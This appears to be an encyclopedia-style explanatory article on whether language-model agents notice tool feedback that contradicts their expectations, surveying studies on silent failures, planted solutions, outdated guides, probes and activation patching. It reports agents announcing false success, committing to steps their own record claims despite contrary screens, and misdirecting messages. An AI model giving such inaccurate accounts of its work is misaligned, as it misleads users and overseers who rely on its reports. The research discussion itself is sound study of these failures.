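# Whether Language-Model Agents Register Feedback That Contradicts Their Expectations

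## What it means for an agent to register a contradiction

A language-model agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, querying a database or sending a payment. The software carries out the action and shows the model the result, and the model chooses again. Most results fit the assumptions behind the agent's earlier steps, but some contradict them, as when a command fails, a service has disappeared, or a tool returns a figure that cannot be right if the last action worked. Such a contradiction can leave a trace inside the model, in its written reasoning, in its next action or in its final report. A trace in one of these places does not guarantee a trace in the others, so whether the agent registers the contradiction is a separate question for each.

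### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a typical case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI. The software assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds with a message, which ends the turn. In Bolin's example, the message states that the agent has added the file the user asked for, but the loop would end in the same way if the file were not there.

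Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the same procedure as one equation:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Cₜ is the context, all the text available to the model at step t; aₜ is the action it chose; oₜ is the observation, the text or screen content that came back; and ⊕ means "append". The model observes the world only through o, which can contain little information. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file may change the state of a computer and print nothing.

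Engineers call the software around the model the harness, though usage has not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the harness, which calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop, from the scaffolding, which covers the system prompt, the tool descriptions and what the agent carries over from step to step. It also notes that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. The broad sense is more useful here, because an observation has to pass through all of that software before the model can read it. Codex, for instance, replaces a long history with a shorter list of items once the conversation passes a size limit, and in an early version the model wrote the replacement summary itself. The original observation may then be gone, leaving only an account of it.

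That account belongs to the agent's record, its log of what it did and what it took the result to be. In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) treat record and observation as separate inputs. In their example, according to the record, the agent tapped the Wi-Fi toggle and completed the task of turning Wi-Fi on, but the current screen shows the toggle off. They note that software often writes the record from what the action was meant to do, before anything has checked its effect.

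### Where the expectation sits

Suppose an agent in a firm's accounts department pays suppliers through a tool that takes a name and an amount. The amount is in dollars. One morning the company that runs the tool switches the unit to cents and tells nobody, and the tool goes on returning "ok". The agent has $10,000 in the account and three invoices to pay, for $250, $400 and $120. Its expectation that "250" will move $250 could sit in any of these places:

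- In trained habit. Much of the text about payments that the model learned from presumably gives amounts in whole currency units, so it may write 250 without anything in the context telling it to.
- In the prompt, where a tool description from last year still reads "amount in US dollars".
- In the plan: pay all three, leaving $9,230.
- In the record, as "Step 1: paid Harlow Ltd $250".
- In an explicit prediction, such as "after this call the balance should read 9,750.00".

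The place matters because it decides what anyone can check. A prediction of the balance needs only a subtraction. A habit appears nowhere in the text, and an observer has to infer it from what the agent does. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* gives the explicit version a formula, which in Gumaan's notation is

ôₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | d, Cₜ, aₜ)

A language model takes a description of the environment d, the history and the chosen action, and generates a predicted observation ô. Software can then compare ô with the real observation. Most agents make no such prediction, and their expectations date from when they were built. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, call the resulting problem a mismatch between build time and run time. In their example, a tool that labels users by interest used to return "local sports" for a man who watches local football videos. After an update, it returns "blockchain"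 because one of the videos mentions fan tokens.

### One payment, four levels

The agent calls the tool with "Harlow Ltd" and 250, and the tool returns "ok". Only $2.50 has left the account instead of $250, but no text in the context shows this, so the agent has no contradiction to register yet. The contradiction appears in the context when the agent reads the balance through a different tool, which still reports dollars. The balance is 9,997.50, but a full payment would have left 9,750.00.

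The model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes the text, may now *represent* the mismatch. A researcher might be able to tell from them that the payment fell short. The model may still write that Harlow is paid and then pay the next supplier with an amount of 400, which sends $4.00.

Alternatively, the agent may *state* the mismatch, writing in its reasoning that the balance has dropped by only $2.50 and the payment is probably still pending. That is a fair guess and a good reason to look the payment up. If the agent's next call sends 400 anyway, it has stated the contradiction but not acted on it.

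In a better run, the agent *acts on* the contradiction. It looks up the transaction, sees that it was for $2.50, and sends 40,000 and 12,000 for the remaining invoices, so both suppliers get their money. The account ends at $9,477.50 instead of $9,230.00 because Harlow is still owed $247.50.

The last level is whether the agent reports the contradiction. If it corrects its conduct but ends with the message "All three invoices paid in full", it has still misinformed the user. Researchers call such a claim a false success, meaning that the agent announces a completed task when the state of the environment shows otherwise. In the run that passes every level, the agent tops up Harlow's payment with 24,750 cents and tells the user that the unit changed.

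An agent can reach one level without reaching the ones before it. It could switch to cents without mentioning the change, or report a problem it did nothing about. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models, the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. After a fault, the reasoning versions treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the non-reasoning versions, yet changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered the task no more often. Some of this difference may come from the measures. Kraishan scored noticing from what the agent wrote, so a silent correction counted as a failure to notice, while any change of tool or argument counted as a new plan, even if it had nothing to do with the fault. Still, a single score for "handled the failure" would have hidden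 the difference between noticing and acting.

A wrong next action can also have several causes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes between misidentifying the situation, preferring the wrong outcome, and acting inconsistently with available information. Any of these could explain why an agent sends 400 after reading the odd balance.

### Errors, silent failures, changes and noise

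How an agent ought to respond depends on whether the environment announces the failure and on whether its cause will last.

An explicit error makes it obvious that a call failed. For example, the payment tool might return "unknown argument: amount" or time out. The agent should read the message and, depending on the error, correct the argument, find another tool, or try again. A payment that times out needs some care because the money may have left before the connection dropped, in which case a blind retry would pay twice. Agents are fairly good at noticing explicit errors, and in Kraishan's trials they treated them as a problem 91.3% of the time.

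A silent failure returns a normal-looking result. Zhang and colleagues call their version a silent error. The value must differ from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, yet be plausible, fit the expected format and carry no failure signal. Kraishan's agents treated plausible wrong values as a problem in 58.8% of trials, but that rate is less impressive given that they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded.

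Live services fail in this way too. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports queries to a commercial people-search service for staff of a given seniority. The term "vp" returned 28,417 people and "vice_president" returned none, both with the status code for success. A company-size range written with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as no range at all, because the service had ignored the filter. An agent could not detect the fault from one of these responses alone. It should make a comparison, such as running the same query without the filter, or test the postcondition, a statement of what must be true if the action worked. For the payment, the postcondition is that the balance has fallen by $250.

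Sometimes an agent has nothing to compare the feedback with. Zhang and colleagues left out-of-date values out of their benchmark because an agent could recognise one only from earlier or dated evidence that it never sees. The fault is also not always in the model. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain from agent through wrapper and interface to tool.

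The switch to cents is a silent, unannounced change that persists. Such changes can also cause visible errors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes an interface that drops several fields in an upgrade, after which the agent's calls start to return errors. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) is a census of servers that supply tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. It calls a change "silent semantic" when the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or the destination changes. The public registry keeps no versions of the tool definitions, so it has no record of changes in what a tool does. After a lasting change, the agent has to repair the step that exposed it, stop using the old rule in later calls, and review the calls it made after the rule went out of date. Continuing to use the old rule after feedback has shown it to be wrong is called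 perseveration, a term from psychology.

Noise should not change the rule. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a command to turn off the lights that works 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing because of network delay. Li and colleagues saw the result count of a repeated query go from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042, so they treated answers within a set tolerance as the same. They also found that one vendor used the same code to reject malformed requests and requests sent too often. They resent the request to tell which it was, since a malformed request is rejected every time. Repeating an action is the right response to suspected noise if the repetition is harmless, so the accounts agent should reread a balance but should not repeat a payment.

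The experiments are also noisy. In Kraishan's fault-free runs, two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so an agent that ends in an unusual state after a fault might have ended there without the fault.

### Surprisal, linear probes and AUROC

Surprisal puts a number on how unexpected a piece of text was to a model. For a token, the word or word fragment in which models process text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before seeing it:

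S(x) = −log₂ p(x)

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. The surprisal of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) cautions that a "surprised" model is surprised only in this information-theoretic sense.

An unexpected result is also different from a contradictory one. If a payment goes wrong but the payment tool returns "ok", and the model had given that answer a probability of 0.98, the surprisal is only 0.03 bits. A random transaction number of 16 hexadecimal digits has a surprisal of about 64 bits but contradicts nothing. Experiments are needed to show whether surprisal can still detect contradictions.

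A linear probe tests whether a model's internal activations contain particular information. For the payment agent, a researcher would collect many runs, label each by whether the payment arrived in full, and save the vector v that one of the model's layers computes just before the model acts. The researcher then fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·v + b is high for runs where the payment fell short and low for the others, and tests the probe on tasks not used to fit it. The model's own weights do not change. If the probe succeeds, v contains information about whether the payment fell short, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

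A probe might infer a fact itself rather than find it in the model. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, probed Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss for hidden facts about games. To guard against this problem, they also fitted the same simple kind of predictor to the raw information in the prompt. That predictor stayed near chance for two quantities, the type of opponent and the equilibrium of the game, so the model had worked out something that was not readily available in the prompt. Even then, a successful probe does not establish that the model uses the information when it chooses an action.

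Researchers usually score probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.0. AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so it is hard to compare with a detection rate. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B reached an AUROC of 98.2% on hazardous medical cases, while the model flagged 45.1% of the hazards in its answers, and calls the difference a 53-point gap. The subtraction means little because the two percentages measure different things, though the contrast is striking.

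### Four views of what goes wrong

One view is that agents follow habit. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them, and concluded in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* that agents use the environment to fetch what a learned routine calls for and ignore the rest. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues place the failure later, in models that represent the contradiction internally but then decide by their own record. Gumaan, who worked with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, blames the harness, which pastes the failed call back into the context and so makes the model more likely to write it again. The most hopeful view is that these are weaknesses of particular models, and that better models, or the same ones given more room to reason, will overcome them.

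## The view that agents follow habit and pass over unexpected observations

On this view, an agent looks in an observation for the information it wanted and mostly ignores the rest. Suppose the accounts agent checks the balance only to see whether it can afford the $400 invoice. It finds $9,997.50 and pays. The same figure shows that the previous payment fell $247.50 short, but the agent wasn't looking for that. Agents that work like this should overlook good news as readily as bad. They should also stick to plans that the environment no longer supports, and further training on a routine should make them more prone to these errors.

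### Solution injection

Engländer and colleagues tested the case where the unexpected observation is helpful by planting solutions for agents to find, a method they call solution injection. They wanted to measure environmental curiosity, their term for the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

The experiments used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs, such as processing data or administering a system. SWE-Bench Verified tasks involve fixing real issues in software projects on GitHub, and AppWorld tasks are everyday chores in simulated apps, such as those for email, payments and music. In the first two, the solution was in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was available through an extra command, described in the help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

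Each agent tried each task ten times. An attempt counted as a discovery if one of the agent's commands brought the solution into its context, and as an interaction if any command referred to the solution, for instance to read or run it. The measure is then the chance that at least one of k attempts interacts:

interaction@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

n is the number of attempts, c is the number of attempts with an interaction, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 1, interaction@k reduces to c/n, the share of attempts with an interaction. An agent that uses the file in 2 of 10 attempts at a task has an interaction@1 of 20% and an interaction@5 of 78%. Discovery@k uses the same formula but counts discoveries instead of interactions.

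The table gives discovery@1 followed by interaction@1, in percent. The models are OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning further trained on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | GLM-4.7 | Command A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2 / 37.1 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 79.7 / 50.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2 / 17.4 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 93.9 / 14.8 |
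| AppWorld | 97.5 / 0.5 | 100.0 / 0.3 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

The gap is widest in AppWorld, where agents see the documentation in over 90% of attempts but use the command in under 7%. The prompt told agents to call up the help text before doing anything else, so the high discovery rate is less meaningful than it seems. In one run, gpt-oss-120b copied out the list of available apps, which included "solution" between the note-taking app and the bill-splitting app, and went straight on to work out how to use the phone app.

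Without a planted solution, gpt-oss-120b completed between 40% and 46% of attempts on each benchmark, so it could have benefited from one. Planting a solution raised its success rate by 11.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench.

Still, agents do not always pass over unexpected observations. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b had an interaction@10 of 82.5%, so on most tasks it opened the file in at least one of its ten attempts. On AppWorld, the figure was only 5.3%.

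### Tools, reasoning and prompts

Extra tools made agents less likely to explore their environment. On SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file-editing tool. Adding the editor cut the interaction@1 of gpt-oss-120b from 16.0% to 8.4% in one harness and from 17.4% to 11.3% in another. They attribute the drop to agents with an editor going straight to editing, while agents without one have to examine their surroundings first. Agents that used the solution reached it at about the same point with the editor (step 18) as without it (step 15), so the editor seems to suppress investigation, not just delay it.

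The editor also improved the agents' performance. A version of Command A trained on software tasks rose from 34.1% to 40.4% on the ordinary SWE-Bench with the editor. This conflicts with the paper's claim that the configurations that maximise curiosity also do best on the unmodified benchmarks. The claim holds for the prompts tested on Terminal-Bench, but not for the tools.

More reasoning helped a good deal on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench. When gpt-oss-120b saw the solution in a Terminal-Bench attempt, it used the solution 17.7% of the time at low reasoning effort, 36.7% at medium and 45.7% at high. On SWE-Bench, the overall interaction rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, partly because the model found the file far more often. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every setting.

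The effect of prompting is perhaps the best evidence for the habit view. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the Terminal-Bench solution in 23.1% of attempts. An instruction to explore first raised this to 29.3%, and adding a request to be curious or to reflect after each step raised it only to between 30% and 31%. The most effective prompt, which produced the Terminal-Bench figures in the table, required the agent to investigate every file it discovered before starting on the task, and the rate rose to 37.1%. Even with this explicit instruction, the model left the file alone in more than half of the attempts in which it saw it.

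Engländer and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026. Those models may well do better, given how much reasoning effort matters. The study's one comparison between model generations had mixed results. GLM-4.7 used the solution more often than its predecessor GLM-4.5 on Terminal-Bench (49.9% against 35.2%) but less often on AppWorld (0.3% against 2.5%).

### Did the models think it was cheating?

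A model could easily take a file called solution.sh, next to a task that looks like a test, for an answer key. If it leaves the file alone, it may be trying not to cheat, in which case the experiment measures honesty and not inattention. The prompts on all three benchmarks may encourage this, since they require the agent to "complete the task all by yourself". That wording was probably meant only to stop the agent from asking the user for help, which the same sentence forbids, but a model could read it more broadly.

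Engländer and colleagues did check for deliberate avoidance. They had GLM-4.7 read the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each sighting of the solution, in the attempts that never used it, and sort each attempt into one of five categories:

- the agent never mentions the solution
- it mentions the solution but makes no plan to use it
- it suspects a trap
- it says it prefers its own approach
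- it plans to use the solution but doesn't

No attempt by gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 fell into the category for suspecting a trap. But there was no category for thinking that something was against the rules, which is different from suspecting a trap. An attempt in which a model thought this would presumably have been counted under "prefers its own approach", or under "mentions it" if the model gave no reason.

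In the relevant gpt-oss-120b attempts, the agent never mentioned the solution in 96.8% of cases on SWE-Bench, but in only 50.0% on Terminal-Bench. In another 44.6% of the Terminal-Bench attempts, it mentioned the solution and moved on, and in 4.9% it stated a preference for working independently. According to the paper's discussion, the agent's reasoning does not mention the solution at all in such attempts, which is roughly accurate for SWE-Bench but wrong for Terminal-Bench.

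Several other results count against the cheating explanation. gpt-oss-120b used the solution at almost the same rate (37.5%) when it was in a README.md file, although a neutral file name should have helped if the label put models off. Giving the file a name with an instruction to read it first didn't help on SWE-Bench either. More reasoning led to more use, even though it gives a model more opportunity to develop qualms. When the experimenters interrupted gpt-oss-120b as it discovered the solution and asked whether anything it had observed could be relevant, interaction rose from 37.1% to 53.3%, even though the message gave no permission to use the file.

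A direct instruction to run the file raised interaction to 95.0%. This result fits both explanations, because the instruction draws the agent's attention to the file and also removes doubts about permission to run it.

The study therefore can't rule out that scruples kept the models from using the file. Scruples are unlikely to be the main cause on SWE-Bench, where the models hardly ever mentioned the file, though a model could in principle have learned to avoid answer keys without commenting on them. The question is more open on Terminal-Bench. In a cleaner test, the prompt would permit the agent to use anything it finds, or the environment would contain something useful that nobody could mistake for an answer key, such as a note that a service the task needs has moved to a new address.

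### When the environment contradicts the plan

A planted solution does not contradict anything the agent expects, and an agent that ignores it can still finish the task in the usual way. Evidence that agents follow habit has to come from cases where the usual way has stopped working.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with feedback that explicitly contradicted their expectations. The researchers built 830 questions about the contents of databases and 4,450 functions for querying them, and gave every question at least two separate routes to the answer. When the agent called the first function that could lead to the answer, the software disabled that function and returned a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function." Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o, and from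 64.1% to 35.3% for Qwen 2.5 72B. The two Llama models tested lost similar proportions of their accuracy.

In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, the search tool that agents used to find functions never returned the right one, so most of the failures have a cause other than agents ignoring the notice. These agents may have read the notice, looked for a replacement and not found one. In another 12% to 26% of failures, the right function appeared in the results but the agent never used it. This fits the habit view better, though the agent may not have recognised what the function was for. With only three functions, all described in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy when one of them failed. Any agent would probably lose some accuracy, because a question with one route left to the answer is harder than a question with two.

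In a more telling side experiment, Wang and colleagues gave agents only functions that could not answer the question, so the sensible course was to give up. Llama 3.3 70B often did, while Qwen 2.5 72B generally carried on without recognising that the task was impossible.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where a failure is visible in the environment but not reported by an error message. In one example, an agent in a simulated company has to tell two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, that their passwords are invalid. After writing to Mike, it tries to open its chat with Mark, but the click doesn't work and the screen still shows the chat with Mike. The agent carries on as if the click had worked and sends Mark's message to Mike.

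To make such moments repeatable, Zhang and colleagues froze runs at the point where the screen contradicted the previous step and asked each model for its next action. A second model, o4-mini, judged whether the action was faithful to what the screen showed. In this category, the rate of clearly unfaithful actions was 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38.5% for GPT-4o and 56.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Across the whole benchmark, o4-mini agreed with human annotators on only about 76% of a sample of 160 cases, so small differences between models aren't meaningful. Zhang and colleagues also chose moments where agents were prone to go wrong, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, even the best model acted against the evidence on the screen in about a fifth of cases.

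But ignoring the unexpected is sometimes the right policy. The same benchmark includes irrelevant pop-ups, such as advertisements and surveys, and most models rarely responded to them wrongly. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.2%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15.0%). An agent that investigated everything would do badly here, so the habit view needs evidence that agents can't tell a distraction from a warning.

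Expectations can also come from outdated instructions. In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a goal and a guide to reaching it, then changed the environment so that the guide no longer fitted but the task could still be solved. Their benchmark, also called MIRAGE, is unrelated to MIRAGE-Bench. In a navigation game, GPT-4.1 mini reached its destination 85% of the time with a correct guide and 65% with an outdated one. GPT-4o mini fell from 63% to 24%, below its 32% with no guide. Only five people took part, so the comparison with them is rough. They also did worse at navigation with an outdated guide (78% against 96%), but in the cooking tasks they succeeded every time with one, while Qwen3-235B dropped from 93% to 72%.

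Two of their examples show different failures. In one, a guide written in summer tells the agent to turn left at some green firs and red bushes. In winter, the agent sees firs and bushes covered in snow, decides that they aren't the ones in the guide, and walks past the turning. In the other, the guide sends the agent to a farm for corn, but the corn isn't ripe. The shop has corn in stock, but the agent reasons that it shouldn't buy any because the guide says to get it from the farm. The first agent never realised that the guide was out of date. The second stated the problem and followed the guide anyway, so its example fits detecting a contradiction without acting on it at least as well as it fits overlooking one.

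Warning agents that the guide might be wrong had mixed effects. A warning raised success from 48% to 60% when stored ingredients went missing in the cooking game, but lowered it from 22% to 16% when the guide gave the wrong number of steps to walk. With a perfect cooking guide, a warning lowered success from 65% to 58% because the agent began to doubt accurate instructions. This suggests that agents judge poorly when to depart from the plan, and that telling them to be more suspicious does not improve their judgment.

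This behavior may also be excessive obedience rather than habit or inattention. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a guide that comes with the task carries some authority, so an agent may follow it too far. The result is much the same for the user, but the remedy might differ, because an obedient agent may only need to know that the goal takes priority over the guide.

### Where the habit comes from

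Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents pass over unexpected observations because of their training data. Developers often teach a model to act as an agent by fine-tuning it on trajectories, which are records of successful runs, usually by a stronger model. In these runs, the tools return roughly what the plan requires. A model trained on them practices looking for specific information and using it, but rarely practices revising a plan because of something it wasn't looking for.

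The researchers tested part of this view by fine-tuning Command A on different sets of tasks. For each task they kept only the shortest successful run, which presumably also removed many detours. On AppWorld, a model trained narrowly on AppWorld tasks succeeded more often on a single attempt than one trained on a broad range of terminal tasks (44.2% against 34.5%). But it used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%), and over ten attempts the broadly trained model solved slightly more tasks. The narrow training seems to have made the model better at one approach and less likely to try others. However, the differences in how often the models used the planted solution are small, and training on the matching domain could also increase its use. On SWE-Bench, the model trained on software tasks used the solution more often than the one trained on terminal tasks.

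The clearest evidence that training creates habits comes from *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which renamed the actions in 16 test environments, using either synonyms or meaningless symbols. The actions still did the same things, and the prompt still described each one, so the change should barely affect the performance of an agent that reads the descriptions.

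Models without trajectory training mostly coped with the renamings, but trained ones often did not. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score on SciWorld, a text game about science experiments, from 54.6 to 81.2. The trained model scored 65.5 under one renaming and 54.5 under the other, so much or nearly all of the gain depended on the old names. It kept most of its gain on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where training raised its score from 9.6 to 88.9 and it still scored above 80 after either renaming.

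In ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, Gu and colleagues changed the command "go to" to "navigate to". A trained agent kept writing "go to" even after repeated messages that the action was invalid. In another case, an agent kept writing "click" although the environment's list of valid actions included "press" and not "click". Untrained models almost never used the old names, so the first mistaken call must come from training. The repeats are harder to attribute because, as Gumaan argues, a failed call that stays in the context may itself make the next one more likely.

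Gu and colleagues also measured the preference directly by offering the old and the new name side by side, with both of them working. Their measure, interface reliance, compares how often the agent uses each:

IR = exp( (1/K) Σₖ log[(oldₖ + 1) / (newₖ + 1)] )

K is the number of tasks, and oldₖ and newₖ count the calls under each name in task k. A score of 1 means no preference. An agent that made nine calls under the old name and none under the new one in every task would score 10. On ALFWorld, AgentLM-70B, a Llama 2 model trained on trajectories, scored 9.9. GPT-3.5 scored 0.96, and Qwen3-14B without trajectory training scored 1.23.

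Interface reliance does not explain every large drop. On WebShop, AgentLM-70B fell from 50.2 to 2.3 under one renaming and to 0 under the other, yet its interface reliance there was 0.93, which indicates no preference for the old names. GPT-5 mini, which had no such training, also fell from 36.2 to 1.3 under one of the renamings, so renaming WebShop's actions probably made the task harder for some models for reasons other than habit.

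Longer training can weaken the habit. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B over eight passes through the data, its performance on renamed database tasks fell and then recovered, though in SciWorld the gap persisted throughout. Engländer and colleagues tried to train for curiosity in three ways: selecting runs with inquisitive first turns, removing and restoring files mid-run, and inserting bad turns that the model had to recover from. None made the model use the planted solutions more often.

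## The view that models detect the contradiction but act on their own record

An agent can also register an unexpected result but give it too little weight. Suppose the accounts agent's record reads "Step 1: paid Harlow Ltd $250", but the balance shows only $2.50 has left the account. On this view, the model's activations represent the shortfall, but the record has more influence on what the agent does next. If so, editing the record should change the decision more than editing the observation. A probe should also be able to detect the shortfall in the activations even when it doesn't affect the model's decision.

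### Five versions of one moment

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested both predictions on decision models. A decision model reads a description of the agent's situation and a question with a fixed set of answers, such as the available actions. It gives each answer a probability in a single pass without writing text, so it is faster and cheaper than a model that reasons in writing. The open models in the study have between 0.8 and 12 billion parameters, and the closed one, Jev, runs only as a hosted service. The results therefore concern a small component that some agents use to choose actions. A large model that reasons before acting can compare the record with the observation, so it might behave differently.

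The researchers took 1,235 moments at which an action should have finished a task or a necessary part of one, and built five versions of each. For the task of turning on Wi-Fi, they would look like this:

- *Done*: the log contains the tap on the toggle, and the screen shows Wi-Fi on.
- *Done + claim*: the same, and the record adds that the task is complete.
- *Honest*: the agent has not tapped yet, the log does not mention a tap, and the screen shows Wi-Fi off.
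- *Logged*: the log contains the tap, but the screen still shows Wi-Fi off.
- *Logged + claim*: the same failed tap, and the record says that the task is complete.

In each version, the model can commit to the step having worked. On phones this means declaring the task complete, in the household game ALFWorld it means moving on to the next step, and in the simulated shop WebShop it means buying the product. If L(v) is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to committing in version v, three contrasts separate the influences on it:

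Δ_observation = L(done) − L(logged)

Δ_log = L(logged) − L(honest)

Δ_claim = L(logged + claim) − L(logged)

The first changes what the screen shows and keeps the record fixed. The second adds the logged attempt and the third adds the claim of success, while the screen still shows that nothing has happened. A difference of 0.7 means the probability roughly doubled. The table gives the averages for Jev and decider-4b, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and how often each committed wrongly in the *logged + claim* version.

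| Domain | Model | Wrong commitments | Observation | Log | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | decider-4b | 95% | +0.05 | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| Phones | Jev | 88% | +0.61 | +2.31 | +0.95 |
| ALFWorld | decider-4b | 90% | +1.19 | +2.60 | +1.28 |
| ALFWorld | Jev | 95% | +0.98 | +4.41 | +1.16 |
| WebShop | decider-4b | 100% | +0.02 | +3.71 | +0.07 |
| WebShop | Jev | 99% | +0.20 | +2.75 | +0.57 |

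Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran four models in all three domains. The rate of wrong commitments ranged from 53% to 100%. In all 12 model-domain combinations, either the log or the claim had a larger average effect than the observation.

A logged attempt is some evidence of success, so the log can reasonably have some effect. But the observation should override it, especially in ALFWorld, where the game displays "Nothing happens." The most damaging result is that when the record indicated success, switching the observation from failure to success raised the log-probability of committing by at most 0.24. For decider-4b on phones and in WebShop, the switch made no measurable difference.

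The researchers wrote these false claims themselves, but models produce them too. When Qwen3.5-9B was shown the unchanged screen and summarised failed phone steps, 78 of its 200 summaries reported success, according to an automatic check that no person verified. After a false summary, decider-4b declared the task complete in 77% of cases, compared with 26% after an accurate one.

The preference for the record seems to arise before a language model is trained as a decision model. The base version of Qwen3.5-4B, from which the researchers' two 4B decision models derive, already responded far more to the claim (+0.51) than to the screen (+0.02). Scale may help a little, since Kev-9B was the only model on phones that responded more to the screen than to the log or the claim taken separately, but it still declared 65% of the falsely claimed tasks complete.

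### What the activations contain

To find out whether the evidence reaches the model, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained linear probes to tell from the activations whether the last step had worked. They tested the probes on apps, tasks and shopping goals held out of training. The cleanest comparison uses only versions in which the record claims success, because the probe must then rely on the observation. In WebShop, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.00, while the models' own probabilities of committing reached 0.53 to 0.65. In ALFWorld, the probes again reached 1.00, while the models' probabilities reached 0.72 to 0.96.

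The probe's perfect score is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. It shows little more than that the model received the text, because a simple classifier that read only the input text also scored 1.00 in both domains. Failures there leave a fixed trace, such as "Nothing happens." or an unselected option, and almost any representation of the text will preserve it. The models still failed to use evidence that a word counter could find, so their poor decisions remain a real finding.

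Phone tasks are a harder test because no fixed phrase marks a failure. The model has to infer from a long list of screen elements whether the goal has been met. A text classifier scored only 0.59, while probes on the three models that ran in every domain scored 0.77 to 0.80. When only claimed successes were included, whether true or false, the probes scored 0.74 to 0.79 and the models' own outputs 0.51 to 0.61. These models apparently encoded information about the outcome that their decisions did not reflect. However, the text classifier counted words and word pairs on the screen and had no access to the goal, so a better classifier might come closer to the probes. For the smallest model, Kev-0.8B, the probe's advantage over the output was within the margin of error.

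Probes can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), activations from early in a chain of reasoning lead to success more often than later ones, so a probe could recover the position and guess from that. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, trained a control probe on the shuffled labels, and subtracted its AUROC from the real probe's. The five matched versions give similar protection. Every moment supplies both successes and failures, so a probe can't score well on them just by recognising which tasks are hard.

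Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the model uses the information, because activations contain much information that doesn't affect the next choice. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

### Where the record takes over

In activation patching, the researchers run the model on two matched versions of the input, such as *logged* and *logged + claim*, and measure how much its probability of committing differs. They then rerun one version, but at a single layer they copy in the other version's activations at the position where the model gives its answer. If the probability then matches the other version's, the copied activations carried the full effect of the claim. If it doesn't change, the claim's effect had not reached that position by that layer.

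In decider-4b, which has 32 layers, patching before layer 16 had no effect. Patching at layer 24 restored 60% of the observation's effect on phones and 72% in ALFWorld, but only 25% and 21% of the claim's effect. By layer 30, it restored 62% and 46% of the claim's effect. The order was the same in the larger decider-12b, so the observation seems to influence the decision some layers before the record does.

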